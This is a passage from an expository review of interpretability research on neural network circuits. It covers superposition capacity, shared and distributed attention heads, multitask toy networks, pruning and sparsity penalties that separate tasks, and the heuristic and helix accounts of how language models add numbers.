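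The formula leaves out constants and a factor of log *T* from the error condition behind it, and these matter a great deal at this size. With log *T* included, noise would already match the signal at about 1,400 circuits with one active, even if all the constants were 1. The rule that two circuits share at most one neuron per group also limits the number of circuits to at most 4,950 with two copies of each neuron and 330 with six. More copies make each circuit more robust but quickly use up the available combinations.

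*Rotations in Superposition* tests the method, with some adjustments, on hand-written weights. Each circuit has four neurons per layer and, when an on-off signal is on, rotates a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle at every layer. A layer of 1,000 neurons could hold 250 such circuits separately, and the formula would allow 62,500 if its hidden factors were ignored. The test network held 557. With one circuit active, the average circuit did better than guessing the mean through the first four of five rotations, but all 557 did so only through the first two. With three active, at least one circuit did no better than guessing the mean on the first rotation.

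The failures began when the noise was large enough to switch on neurons that should have been off. Those neurons let through more noise, which switched on still more neurons. In a discussion of the results, one of the authors put the safe range at *T*(*d*/*D*)² below 0.004. That gives a limit of 250 circuits here, no more than dedicated neurons would allow. If the same threshold held for circuits with ten neurons per layer, superposition would fit more circuits than dedicated neurons only in layers wider than 2,500 neurons. Many language models have layers wider than that, so the argument could still apply to them, but the gain would be much smaller than the formula suggests.

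### Whether training finds such solutions

These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training produces them. Bushnaq and Mendel warned that real networks probably don't work exactly like their construction, and that nobody knows whether real data is sparse in the right way to encourage such a construction.

Researchers have looked for computation in superposition in small trained networks, and have disagreed about one of them. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. Its error was lower than if it had computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest.

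Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to an unintended feature of the architecture, which added a small mixture of the other inputs to each target output. The network used this mixture, and its advantage grew with the size of the mixture, up to a point, and disappeared without it. When the researchers continued training a successful network on targets without the mixture, its error immediately returned to that of the 50-function solution.

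Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the mixture. (Heimersheim was also an author of the earlier critique.) With the usual squared-error loss, the network still learned half of the 100 functions and ignored the rest. With a fourth-power loss, which penalises large errors more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. The 50-function solution had 28 times the loss of this network.

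Each function in the new network used between five and seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 functions. To check that the choice of neurons identified the function, the researchers took the activity that one function produced and moved it onto another function's neurons. Every time, the network's largest output was the one for the second function. This is strong evidence of computation in superposition, but a network with the same architecture and task may not show it when trained with a different loss.

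Language models train on a different loss, which compares predicted probabilities with the actual next word. The closest toy case is Gibson's *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (2026), which used a closely related loss to train a one-layer network to spread probability evenly over a few tokens from a large vocabulary. This network also gave each token a sparse pattern of shared neurons, though Gibson notes there is no evidence that language models do the same. Results from other toy tasks are less clear. In *Computation in Superposition*, a network trained to recognise valid pairs of first and last names only partly used a hand-designed superposition mechanism.

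*Circuits in Superposition 2* tentatively predicts that each task's circuit will use a small fraction of the neurons, because every neuron that lets signal through also lets noise through. But Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network to compute the AND of every pair of inputs and found dense circuits. Depth may explain the difference. The most serious noise appears only from the second layer on, so sparse circuits would help a network with one computational layer much less. In very preliminary experiments for *Circuits in Superposition 2*, one-layer networks developed sparse connections only when the researchers added noise to the inputs.

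Bushnaq doubts that real models come near the theoretical limit. In early results from splitting up the weights of models such as GPT-2 small, he rarely found more of the simplest circuit pieces than there were neurons in a layer. *Rotations in Superposition* suggests that models may have fewer independent tasks than they seem to. For example, a model may not need separate lookups for the location of the Eiffel Tower and the name of France's capital, because it could reuse one set of neurons for everything that leads to "Paris". The capacity argument does not depend on such reuse.

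### What sharing for lack of room would look like

The capacity argument predicts that two tasks will occupy the same neurons without either using the other's results. Patching activity from one task into the other should then have no sensible effect. Two circuits interfere most when they are active together, so the argument also suggests that a model short of capacity would assign the same neurons to tasks that rarely occur in the same text, whereas tasks are more likely to use each other's results if they are similar.

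The circuits would overlap only as much as expected by chance. In the example with 60 neurons per circuit, two circuits would share 3.6 neurons on average, a Jaccard overlap of about 0.03. If a researcher counted whole MLP blocks instead, the overlap would be 1 even for independent tasks, because every circuit uses every block.

Superposition may also mean that a single task has more than one circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports that repeated searches for one task's circuit can find several that all perform well but share few parts. In the paper's theoretical analysis, this follows from superposition under mild assumptions.

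### What the loss leaves open

Tasks can share attention heads even when the network has plenty of room. The clearest evidence comes from factored sequence processes, artificial data sources in which several hidden processes run side by side and together determine each token. To predict the next token, a model must estimate the hidden state of every process. With five processes of three states each, a joint estimate over all 243 combinations takes 242 numbers, because the probabilities must sum to 1, but five separate estimates take only ten.

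*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) shows that trained transformers use the economical form. In one experiment with five processes, the parts of the residual stream that tracked each process overlapped almost completely before training but became orthogonal (perpendicular to one another) as training progressed. When separate estimates lose information because of noise or dependencies, the models gradually use more dimensions to recover it.

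A 2026 workshop paper, *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, finds that the heads need not divide up in the same way, with each process getting its own. A head has an attention pattern, which sets how much weight it gives each earlier position, and an output matrix, which determines what it writes after reading from those positions. If one head writes *h*₁ and another writes *h*₂, changing their outputs to *h*₁ + *v* and *h*₂ − *v* leaves the sum, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

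A head cannot produce every *v*, but some freedom remains, as an invented example shows. Suppose processes A and B have separate subspaces, and there are two earlier positions. The correct update for A takes 0.8 of the information at position 1 and 0.2 of the information at position 2. The correct update for B takes 0.4 and 0.6. The table below shows two networks that could do this, and its last two columns give how strongly each head writes to each subspace.

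| Network and head | Attention to position 1 | Attention to position 2 | Strength on A | Strength on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, head 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Separate, head 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared, head 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Shared, head 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

In the separate network, head 1 computes all of A and head 2 all of B. In the shared network, each head reads one position and contributes to both processes. The totals are the same. For A, position 1 contributes 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8, and position 2 contributes 0.2. If the attention patterns depend only on position, the two networks give identical outputs on every input.

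Ablation would still give opposite results in the two networks. Removing head 1 destroys only the update for A in the separate network but damages both updates in the shared one. The Jaccard overlap between the circuits for A and B, counted in heads, is 0 in the separate network and 1 in the shared one, although both networks compute the same two independent updates exactly.

### Which arrangements training produced

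*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reports that in trained transformers, some heads specialised in one process, others combined to carry out the update for a single process, and others contributed to several processes at once. Which of these occurred depended on the number of heads, the course of training and the spectrum of the data source, which describes how the influence of past states changes with distance.

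The spectrum could matter because attention weights are never negative. Suppose the correct update adds the information from one step back, subtracts the information from two steps back, adds the information from three steps back, and so on. A single head with a fixed output matrix cannot both add and subtract the same kind of information. Two heads can, if one covers the odd distances and the other covers the even distances with its output reversed, but then neither head would make sense as a complete mechanism.

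To recover the computation in such cases, the paper introduces a measure called effective subspace attention. It combines the heads' attention patterns with what their output matrices write into a given subspace, to show how much each earlier position contributes to that subspace in total. In the invented example, the effective weights for A would be 0.8 and 0.2 in both networks, even though the individual attention patterns are completely different. Using the measure requires knowing which subspace to look at. The study's authors knew this because they had chosen the processes, but researchers working on a language model would first have to find the subspaces.

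The theory predicts that boundaries between attention heads may be arbitrary even where the computation is exact. Two language models, or two training runs of one model, could perform a task in the same way but yield different circuits if researchers define circuits by heads. Circuits defined by subspaces could be the same in both.

Some evidence suggests that computations spread across heads in language models too. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a language model's weight matrices into simpler pieces and examines the pieces that determine where heads attend. Most pieces had some weight in every head of their layer, and none belonged to a single head. The paper treats this as only weak evidence of distributed computation, because the method lets each piece span all the heads from the start, and a piece can have some weight in a head without doing anything important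 there.

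## Small networks trained on several tasks at once

The theory explains why tasks might share parts of a network, but not how often they do in trained networks. Researchers can find out by training a small network on several tasks whose relationship they know, then checking which parts each task uses. Having several tasks also lets them test whether a part is specific to one task.

### The same addition learned twice

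In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) defined circuits as sets of individual weights. They trained a network, froze it, and then trained a mask for one of its tasks. A mask is a set of on-off switches, one for each weight. Most switches start on, and a penalty gradually turns off the weights the task doesn't need. The weights that stay on form the task's circuit. Csordás and colleagues chose weights over neurons because two tasks can use the same neuron through different weights, in which case the neuron does little more than carry signals for both.

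Researchers have asked whether networks put different functions in different weights, and whether a network that needs the same function twice uses the same weights both times.

For the first question, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with a tag indicating which operation to perform. Both operations used the same input and output units, which encourages sharing. Some networks were feedforward, so information passed through the layers once. Others were LSTMs, an older design that works over several time steps and keeps a memory between them. In both kinds, the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the hidden layers between them. Part of the low overlap arises because multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if multiplication used every addition weight, the Jaccard overlap would be only 1/3.8, or 0.26.

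When masks left only the addition circuit in place, a feedforward network tended to add even if the tag specified multiplication. With only the multiplication circuit, it tended to multiply even if the tag specified addition. Under the same masks, an LSTM tended to produce outputs that were not valid numbers, which suggests that its two operations were more intertwined.

For the second question, the network had to compute *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate input and output units for each sum. It could have learned addition once and used the same weights for both sums. The table shows accuracy after removing the circuit for one of the sums, averaged over ten runs (guessing would give 1%).

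| Network | Circuit removed | Accuracy on *a* + *b* | Accuracy on *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | *a* + *b* | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | *c* + *d* | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | *a* + *b* | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | *c* + *d* | 99% | 2% |

The networks had learned the same addition twice, in largely separate weights. This pattern is called a double dissociation, a term from the study of brain damage. If damage to one brain region impairs speech but not vision, and damage to another impairs vision but not speech, the two functions probably depend on different mechanisms. The first result alone could mean only that speech is more fragile.

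One set of neurons in a feedforward network cannot hold two sums at once, so the researchers gave these networks one pair of numbers at a time and set the other pair to zero. The LSTMs could have computed one sum after the other, but they separated the sums even more cleanly. Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing makes reuse difficult. To reuse one adder, a network must deliver both pairs of numbers to it in the same format, but the weights that move the numbers also transform them.

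Lack of room did eventually lead to sharing. In another experiment, a network learned a series of tasks, each recognising handwritten digits after a different fixed shuffle of the pixels. The researchers froze the weights each task used before starting the next, but always left the first layer free to relearn. The tasks shared few weights as long as unused ones remained, even though the network could have undone each shuffle in the first layer and reused everything after it. Sharing rose only when the layers filled up, starting with the small output layer. That fits the capacity argument, though here the researchers created the shortage by freezing weights.

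Masks also revealed partial rules within a single task. On SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice" that a network translates into moves, Csordás and colleagues trained networks on the full range of commands. They then trained a mask on a subset in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while other verbs also appeared in combinations. The masked networks did badly on combinations with "jump". In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output-layer weights for the jump move. A single general rule for "twice" would have survived, because the other verbs needed it. The networks seem to have used some weights only for particular combinations, much as the Othello network had neurons for particular board patterns.

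### Arithmetic operations that help or hinder each other

Masks show which weights two tasks share, but not whether a part learned for one task is useful for the other. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* tests this more directly. The researchers took a one-layer transformer that had grokked one operation modulo 97 and froze either its embedding or its body (the attention and MLP weights). They then put the frozen part into a fresh network and trained the rest on a different operation. They averaged each result over three random seeds.

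Networks learned addition faster with embeddings from subtraction, and subtraction faster with embeddings from addition. Embeddings from multiplication hindered learning of both, and embeddings from either one hindered learning of multiplication. In some combinations the new network failed to generalise even when trained on 90% of all possible pairs. Frozen random embeddings did not prevent generalisation on any of the three operations, so an embedding trained for the wrong operation can be worse than an untrained one.

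Moving the bodies, by contrast, let addition and multiplication speed each other up. A fact about prime numbers may explain why. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number except 0 has a position in this list, counting from zero. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their positions, 2 and 3, and look up position 5, which holds 5, the value of 12 modulo 7. A multiplication network could place the numbers around a circle in this order and then add angles as an addition network does. The two networks would need different embeddings but could use the same body. This would also fit the finding that multiplication embeddings use all frequencies about equally, since the reordering scrambles the regular waves of an addition embedding. But the researchers did not fully reverse-engineer the multiplication networks, so the explanation remains a guess.

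The frozen body from subtraction could not support any of the three operations, even subtraction itself, so a failed transfer is weak evidence that two tasks use different mechanisms. Successful transfers are more informative, but they were limited to a few combinations. The addition embedding helped with 2*a* + *b*, and the multiplication body helped with *ab* + *b*. For (*a* + *b*)³, networks trained from scratch on 30% of the pairs generalised, but networks with a frozen body from any of the three basic operations never did.

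The researchers also trained a network on addition, subtraction and multiplication together. It eventually generalised on all three, but 30% of the pairs was no longer enough for training, and multiplication improved the most slowly. The network's embedding combined the few strong frequencies typical of addition with the broad spread typical of multiplication. Addition and subtraction produced the same frequency pattern in the output scores, even though networks trained on each operation alone differ considerably, so joint training seems to have pushed the two towards a common form.

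Other mixtures made a hard operation easier to learn. Networks needed 80% of the pairs to learn *a*² + *ab* + *b*² alone, but only 30% when they were also trained on *a*² + *b*² and (*a* + *b*)². When the researchers paired *a*³ + *ab* with (*a* + *b*)³, accuracy improved but levelled off below 100%. These experiments show which tasks benefit from being trained together, but not which parts they share, because the researchers didn't remove parts from the jointly trained networks to see which operations failed. The operations could share an embedding and still use separate circuits.

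### Tasks that cannot be learned alone

In some cases one task seems to depend on others. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, built an example from parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Their input has 64 data bits and four control bits, and each control bit selects its own set of four data bits. If only one control bit is on, the network must give the parity of that bit's set. If all four are on, it must give the parity of all 16 data bits in the four sets.

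The researchers trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, using 40 random seeds. When the training data included the four simple tasks, 27 of the 40 networks learned the 16-bit task within two billion samples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. When the data contained only the 16-bit task, none of the 40 learned it.

The likely reason is that the parity of 16 bits is the parity of four smaller parities, so a network that computes the four small ones in its first hidden layer only has to combine four values in the second. Consistent with this, networks with a single hidden layer did worse, with 19 of 40 succeeding and learning much more slowly. They still learned faster than networks trained on the 16-bit task alone, even though they have no second hidden layer in which to combine the small parities, so some of the benefit must have another source. Michaud and colleagues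 also call the task fairly contrived and are unsure how often real tasks behave this way.

If the explanation is mostly right, the circuit for the large task contains the circuits for the small ones. Removing one of the small circuits would then break both its own task and the large task. Under a specificity test, this would count as evidence against the small circuit's boundary, even though the solution depends on the sharing.

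Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, found a similar dependence. He trained small transformers on seven geometric tasks involving 5,075 real cities, such as giving the distance between two of them. The training data contained code names for the cities and the answers, but not the coordinates. Models could not learn to decide whether two line segments between cities cross when trained on that task alone, but they could when it was paired with any one of the other six. Park suspects that the other task gives the model a map of the cities that it can then use for the crossing task.

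Joint training also made separate models more alike. Park compared them using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that is 1 when two sets of representations have the same geometry, apart from rotation and overall size. For models trained on two or three tasks, the score averaged about 0.85 in the later layers he examined, well above the level for single-task models, even though he compared only models with no tasks in common. This is encouraging for carrying findings from one model to another. However, the result concerns how models represent cities, and a model could use the same representation for two tasks through entirely separate parts.

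Which other tasks a network is trained on can matter more than how many there are. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on up to 16 tasks involving integers, then gave them 20 examples of a new task, finding the number before a given one. After training on eight tasks, including finding the number *after* a given one, accuracy on the new task was 72%. Without that related task, it was 17%. With all 16 tasks, it was 21%, rising to 36% when the researchers doubled the training. The figures for eight tasks vary by more than ten points between the three seeds, and dropping a task also gives the remaining ones more training. The drop is still large enough to suggest that the model reused something specific from the related task.

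### Trying to cut one task out

Shared parts make it harder to delete one skill and keep another. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of parity tasks, each with different control and data bits. Each family had three simple tasks and one that combined them. The researchers then removed neurons one by one, starting with those that mattered least to the first family's combined task, and briefly retrained the network on that task to repair the damage.

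Pruning to preserve the first family often failed to delete the second, so the two families did not always have separate neurons. Even after the researchers had removed as many neurons as they could without losing the first family's task, the network could often still recover some of its accuracy on the second family's task. Michaud and colleagues call such tasks entangled. The degree of entanglement depended strongly on the random seed, and in some networks pruning for one family reliably deleted the other. The tasks, data and training procedure were the same each time, so chance can determine whether a circuit has a clean or blurred boundary at the level of neurons.

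The researchers then trained the network for 10,000 more steps with a group-sparsity penalty, which adds up the overall size of each neuron's weights, so training tends to shut down whole neurons instead of making every weight slightly smaller. Afterward, they could remove more neurons without losing the first family's task, and they could no longer recover the second family's task at any level of pruning.

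The extra training used only the first family's combined task, so nothing rewarded the network for keeping the second family. The penalty concentrated the first skill in fewer neurons while the network forgot the second. That is a success for someone who wants a narrow system, but it does not show that the penalty moved the two families into separate neurons, or that a network could hold both skills and keep them apart.

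Michaud and colleagues also looked for a division between neurons in the language model Llama-3.2-1B by pruning it to keep only the skill of predicting Python code. After moderate retraining, removing the parts that seemed least important for Python worked no better than removing parts at random. Either the model has no clear division between Python parts and other parts, or the estimate of importance was too crude to reveal it.

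### Penalties that separate tasks without deleting them

In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) applied a sparsity penalty while the network was learning all its tasks, so forgetting could not produce the separation. Their main network has three hidden layers of 300 neurons. It reads two seven-bit numbers, *a* and *b*, and computes *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*) at once, each on its own set of output units.

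To see which rules a weight serves, the researchers estimated how much each rule's output would change without it. For each rule, they counted only the most important quarter of the weights in each layer. They then gave every counted weight a concentration score. If *p*₁ to *p*₅ are the shares of its importance that belong to the five rules, the score is

(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + *p*₄² + *p*₅² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

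A weight that matters to only one rule scores 1. A weight that matters equally to two rules scores (0.5 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.375, and one that matters equally to all five scores 0. A layer's score is the average of its weights' scores, with more important weights counting for more.

Without a penalty, the median score over 30 runs was 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277 in the three successive blocks of weights leading to the hidden layers. A typical important weight in the deepest block served the equivalent of two or three rules. With a strong penalty, the score in that block rose gradually from 0.516 at epoch 1,000 to 0.883 at epoch 5,000, about what a weight would get if 95% of its importance belonged to one rule. Doubling the penalty gave 0.874, so the effect had levelled off. The first block remained only weakly specialised.

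The cut-off at the top quarter inflates these scores somewhat, because a weight that just misses it for a second rule counts as not serving that rule at all. But the same cut-off applied to every network, so it is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.277 to 0.883.

The kind of penalty also mattered. Penalizing the absolute size of each weight, which pushes unneeded weights to zero, worked best. Penalizing the square of each weight mostly shrinks the large weights and leaves many small ones in place. The squared penalty produced bigger circuits, lower accuracy when the researchers kept only one circuit, and less separation in the deeper layers. Ordinary weight decay resembles the squared penalty, so the usual training pushes networks to separate their tasks less strongly than the training used here.

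A high concentration score also doesn't guarantee a large difference in behaviour. The researchers kept only the weights selected for one rule and compared accuracy on each rule with the full network's. The retained circuit generally did better on its own rule than on the others. This also held for logical rules, for images of digits as inputs, and in a small transformer. But accuracy here means the share of output bits that are right, and guessing gets about half right. In networks trained with extra weight on *ab* or *a*(*a* + *b*), relative accuracy on a circuit's own rule was only 0.16 to 0.19 higher than its average on the other four.

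In a more demanding test, Shi and colleagues connected the circuits by hand. They ran the addition circuit on *a* and *b*, rounded the result to bits, and fed it together with *a* into the multiplication circuit. The combination computed *a*(*a* + *b*) without retraining, and with strong penalties it did at least as well as the full network on that rule. The multiplication circuit still worked when its input came from a new source, which is fairly good evidence that it is a real unit. However, the researchers, not the network, supplied the routing between the two circuits, and Csordás and colleagues think routing is hard for ordinary networks to learn.

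Sparse connections between parts of a network can have a similar effect. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman joined two dense sub-networks that had to communicate to solve a task. The sub-networks took on different functions only when the connections between them were extremely sparse. With even a moderate number of connections, the functions became entangled. A modular architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that tasks will divide between its modules.

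### Separate tasks in the same neurons

The circuits described so far consist of weights or neurons. Two tasks could also share every neuron and still be separate if each used its own subspace. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for this kind of separation in recurrent networks with 256 units. A recurrent network updates the same units at every time step, so it can carry information from one step to the next.

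The networks performed 11 tasks from experimental psychology, which Yang and colleagues had introduced for this purpose in 2019. In the Anti task, the network sees a stimulus and responds in the opposite direction. In DM1, it sees two stimuli and reports the direction of the stronger one. Yang and colleagues had found that whether units formed clear task clusters depended on the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output. Saha and colleagues saw the same contrast. With softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, 74% of units varied much more in Anti than in DM1 or vice versa. With tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, only 30% did. Driscoll and colleagues suggested in 2024 that networks without clear clusters might still have functional structure that isn't aligned with single units.

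This could happen in a network with two units whose activities are *A* + *B* and *A* − *B*, where *A* and *B* are the signals for two tasks. Each unit carries both signals, so removing either one harms both tasks. But half the sum of the activities is *A* and half the difference is *B*, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates the tasks completely.

Saha and colleagues multiply the vector of unit activities by a matrix *Q* and divide the result into three parts, one for each of two tasks and one for everything else. They allow three kinds of matrix, each more flexible than the last.

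- A permutation only reorders the units, so every unit belongs entirely to one part. If this separates the tasks, the network is modular at the level of units.
- An orthogonal matrix rotates the space. The parts can then be any subspaces, as long as they are perpendicular to each other.
- An invertible matrix can also stretch and skew the space, so the subspaces need not be perpendicular. If the activities are *A* + *B* and *B*, for example, subtracting the second from the first isolates *A*, but no rotation separates the two signals fully.

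They train *Q* so that a linear readout can produce the right answers for the first task from the first part and for the second task from the second part. To test the result in the network itself, they set one part to zero at every time step, convert the vector back to unit activities, and let the network continue.

Their double-dissociation index summarises the result in one number:

index = smaller of the two intended falls in accuracy − larger of the two unintended falls

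If the index comes out negative, it is set to zero. Suppose that removing the first part lowers the first task by 60 points and the second by 10, while removing the second part lowers the second task by 50 and the first by 5. The index is the smaller intended drop minus the larger unintended one, or 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. If removing the second part lowered both tasks by 50 points instead, the index would be zero, but the specificity gap would still be positive for both tasks. The index is stricter because a removal that mainly affects its own task cannot offset one that harms both.

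The results for Anti and DM1 were as follows.

| Parts consist of | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Units, grouped by how their activity varies | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Perpendicular subspaces (orthogonal matrix) | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Any subspaces (invertible matrix) | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, a search for a better grouping of units raised the index only to 0.08. Someone who studied that network unit by unit would conclude that the two tasks were thoroughly mixed, but would find a fair degree of separation by studying its subspaces. The softplus network looks modular with either method.

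### Whether the search creates the separation

The researchers optimised the matrix *Q*, which has tens of thousands of adjustable numbers, to separate the two tasks. Such a search might find two separate subspaces in almost any network.

Ablation partly addresses this worry. The optimisation only requires that a readout can extract the right answers from each part, whether or not the network uses them. The ablation test measures the network's own answers, without the readout, on 500 new trials per task.

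This difference was clear in a second set of networks, which judged either the motion or the colour of a noisy display, depending on a cue. The researchers found one direction for motion and one for colour, each explaining about 77% of the variance in the evidence. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The researchers also used an invertible matrix to find a 50-dimensional motion subspace. Removing it lowered motion accuracy from 87% to 51%, which is close to guessing, but lowered colour accuracy only to 84%.

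Testing on new trials guards against a matrix that fits accidents in the training trials, but it doesn't settle whether a flexible enough search would find a separation anywhere. Saha and colleagues therefore ran two controls. In the motion-and-colour networks, the index averaged 0.261 with the learned matrices, 0.0009 with random matrices that stretched the space by the same amounts, and 0.010 when they shuffled the correct answers before optimising. Flexibility alone does not produce the effect. The researchers did not repeat these controls in the 11-task networks.

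The 11-task networks provide a different check because some of their tasks are closely related. One task is DM1 with a delay between the two stimuli, and another is DM1 with a second set of stimuli to ignore. The procedure that separated Anti from DM1 did not separate DM1 from either of these variants. Even with the most favourable settings, the best index for DM1 and either variant was about 0.05 in softplus networks and at most 0.002 in tanh networks.

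These checks make it hard to dismiss the separation as an artefact, but the exact size of the index is less certain. During optimisation, the researchers kept the version of *Q* that produced the largest intended falls in accuracy, which favours a high index. The search can also miss the best matrix. Every orthogonal matrix is invertible, so a perfect search over invertible matrices would do at least as well as one over orthogonal matrices. In the softplus network, however, the invertible search gave 0.70 and the orthogonal search gave 0.73. A low index may therefore sometimes mean that the search failed to find a separation that exists. The figures also cover only three of the 55 possible pairs among the 11 tasks, and only one of those three pairs is unrelated.

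The two subspaces also don't contain the whole of each task's circuit. When the researchers removed the third part in the motion-and-colour networks, accuracy on both tasks fell from 87% to 72%. The networks evidently had some circuitry specific to motion, some specific to colour, and a good deal that served both.

### Why identical tasks can separate and similar ones overlap

These results seem to conflict. Csordás and colleagues found that their networks used separate weights for two identical additions, while Saha and colleagues could not separate tasks that were only similar.

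Whether the tasks share input and output units probably explains much of this. The two additions had separate input and output units, so the network would have had to learn to route signals to and from a shared adder. DM1 and its delayed version use the same input and output units, so one mechanism can serve both without rerouting. When tasks share inputs and outputs but require different operations, as with addition and multiplication or Anti and DM1, training partly separates them in the hidden units.

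The five-rule networks also fit this account, since all five rules share their inputs but have separate outputs, and sharing was greatest near the inputs. But without the sparsity penalty, the deepest block was no more specialised than the first, even though the layout of inputs and outputs was the same. Layout makes some arrangements easier to learn, but the penalty, the activation function and the random seed also influence which one a network learns.

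A language model is closer to the shared layout. Every task uses the same embedding and output weights, which should make it easier for similar tasks to use the same parts. Attention also lets a transformer move information in ways that the feedforward networks and LSTMs could not. But "7 + 5" and "five months after July" arrive as different tokens, somewhat like numbers on separate input units. The model would have to learn to convert both into a common form before one addition mechanism could handle them.

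## How language models add numbers

Researchers have studied addition closely in both single-task networks and language models, so the two can be compared directly, although the task differs slightly. Language models add ordinary whole numbers, so 36 + 59 is 95, without the wraparound of modular addition. In most of the models below, each of these numbers is a single token, so the model must produce "95" in one step rather than digit by digit. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes one camp that holds that language models carry out an algorithm like the rotation method in modular addition networks, and another that holds that they combine many learned patterns.

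### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argued that language models use patterns to do arithmetic. They studied four models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B) without any extra arithmetic training, using plain prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

To find the circuit, they replaced the output of one attention head or MLP block at a time with its output on another arithmetic prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probabilities moved towards that prompt's answer. In Llama3-8B, very few heads mattered, and those copied information about a number or the operator to the equals sign. Most MLP blocks mattered, and those in the second half of the model had their effect at the equals sign. A simple classifier could read the right answer from the residual stream only at that position, and only from layer 16 on.

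When the researchers kept this circuit and replaced everything else with averages, the right answer's logit, measured relative to the highest logit, stayed at 96% of its normal value. But the averages came from other arithmetic prompts, so any part that does the same thing on every arithmetic prompt, such as signalling that a number should come next, would keep doing it even when left out of the circuit.

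They then patched individual neurons. In the later MLP blocks, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough, or 3,200 per operator across 16 layers. To classify a neuron, they recorded which pairs of numbers activated it and which answers its output weights promoted, then combined the two to find the sums on which it helped most. If those sums overlapped enough with the sums that fit a simple rule, they classified the neuron as following that rule.

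Some rules concern one of the numbers, and others concern the result. A neuron may respond when the result lies in a certain range, when it leaves a certain remainder after division, when the digits match a pattern, or when the two numbers are equal. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the 3,200 neurons by such rules. They could not clearly identify a pattern in the other 9%, nearly 300 neurons per operator. They set the threshold for a match at an overlap of 0.6, so the 91% includes neurons that follow their rule only roughly.

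### Adding up the votes

For "226 − 68 =", one neuron in layer 24 is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the logits of numbers in that range. It cannot identify 158 by itself, but other neurons narrow the choice. The table shows how this could work for 36 + 59, using four invented neurons. Each neuron adds one point to every answer that fits its rule.

| Active neuron | 85 | 93 | 94 | 95 | 97 | 105 |
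|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 88 and 97 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result is between 93 and 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result is odd | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result ends in 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Removing the "odd" neuron leaves 95 ahead by three points to two, but removing the "ends in 5" neuron leaves it tied with 93 and 97. Removing one kind of rule should therefore cause errors on some sums but not others, and that is roughly what happened in Llama3-8B. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on sums that fit the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It usually fell less on other sums.

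In a second test, the researchers worked out which rules applied to the numbers in each prompt and removed neurons that implemented those rules. This hurt accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training checkpoint they tested, from the earliest one with good arithmetic onward. They therefore saw no sign of an earlier mechanism that the rules later replaced. The modular addition network, by contrast, memorised its examples first.

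On average, the sums that Llama3-8B got wrong had more neurons with applicable rules than the sums it got right, but those neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker.

About 45% of the neurons important for each operator, including addition, were unique to it, and the rest also mattered for at least one other operator. Arithmetic neurons as a group may be more specialized. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that earlier studies found removing them left many other abilities comparatively unaffected.

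### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, came to a different conclusion about some of the same models. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right.

Kantamneni and Tegmark started with how the models represent a single number, rather than with neurons. They found that nine quantities describe most of what matters for addition. One grows steadily with the number. The other eight are the cosine and sine of the number's position on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The period is how far one has to count before returning to the same point, so the circle of period 10 tracks the last digit and the circle of period 2 tracks whether the number is even. They call all nine quantities together a helix, after the spiral-staircase shape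 that a circle and a steady rise make when combined.

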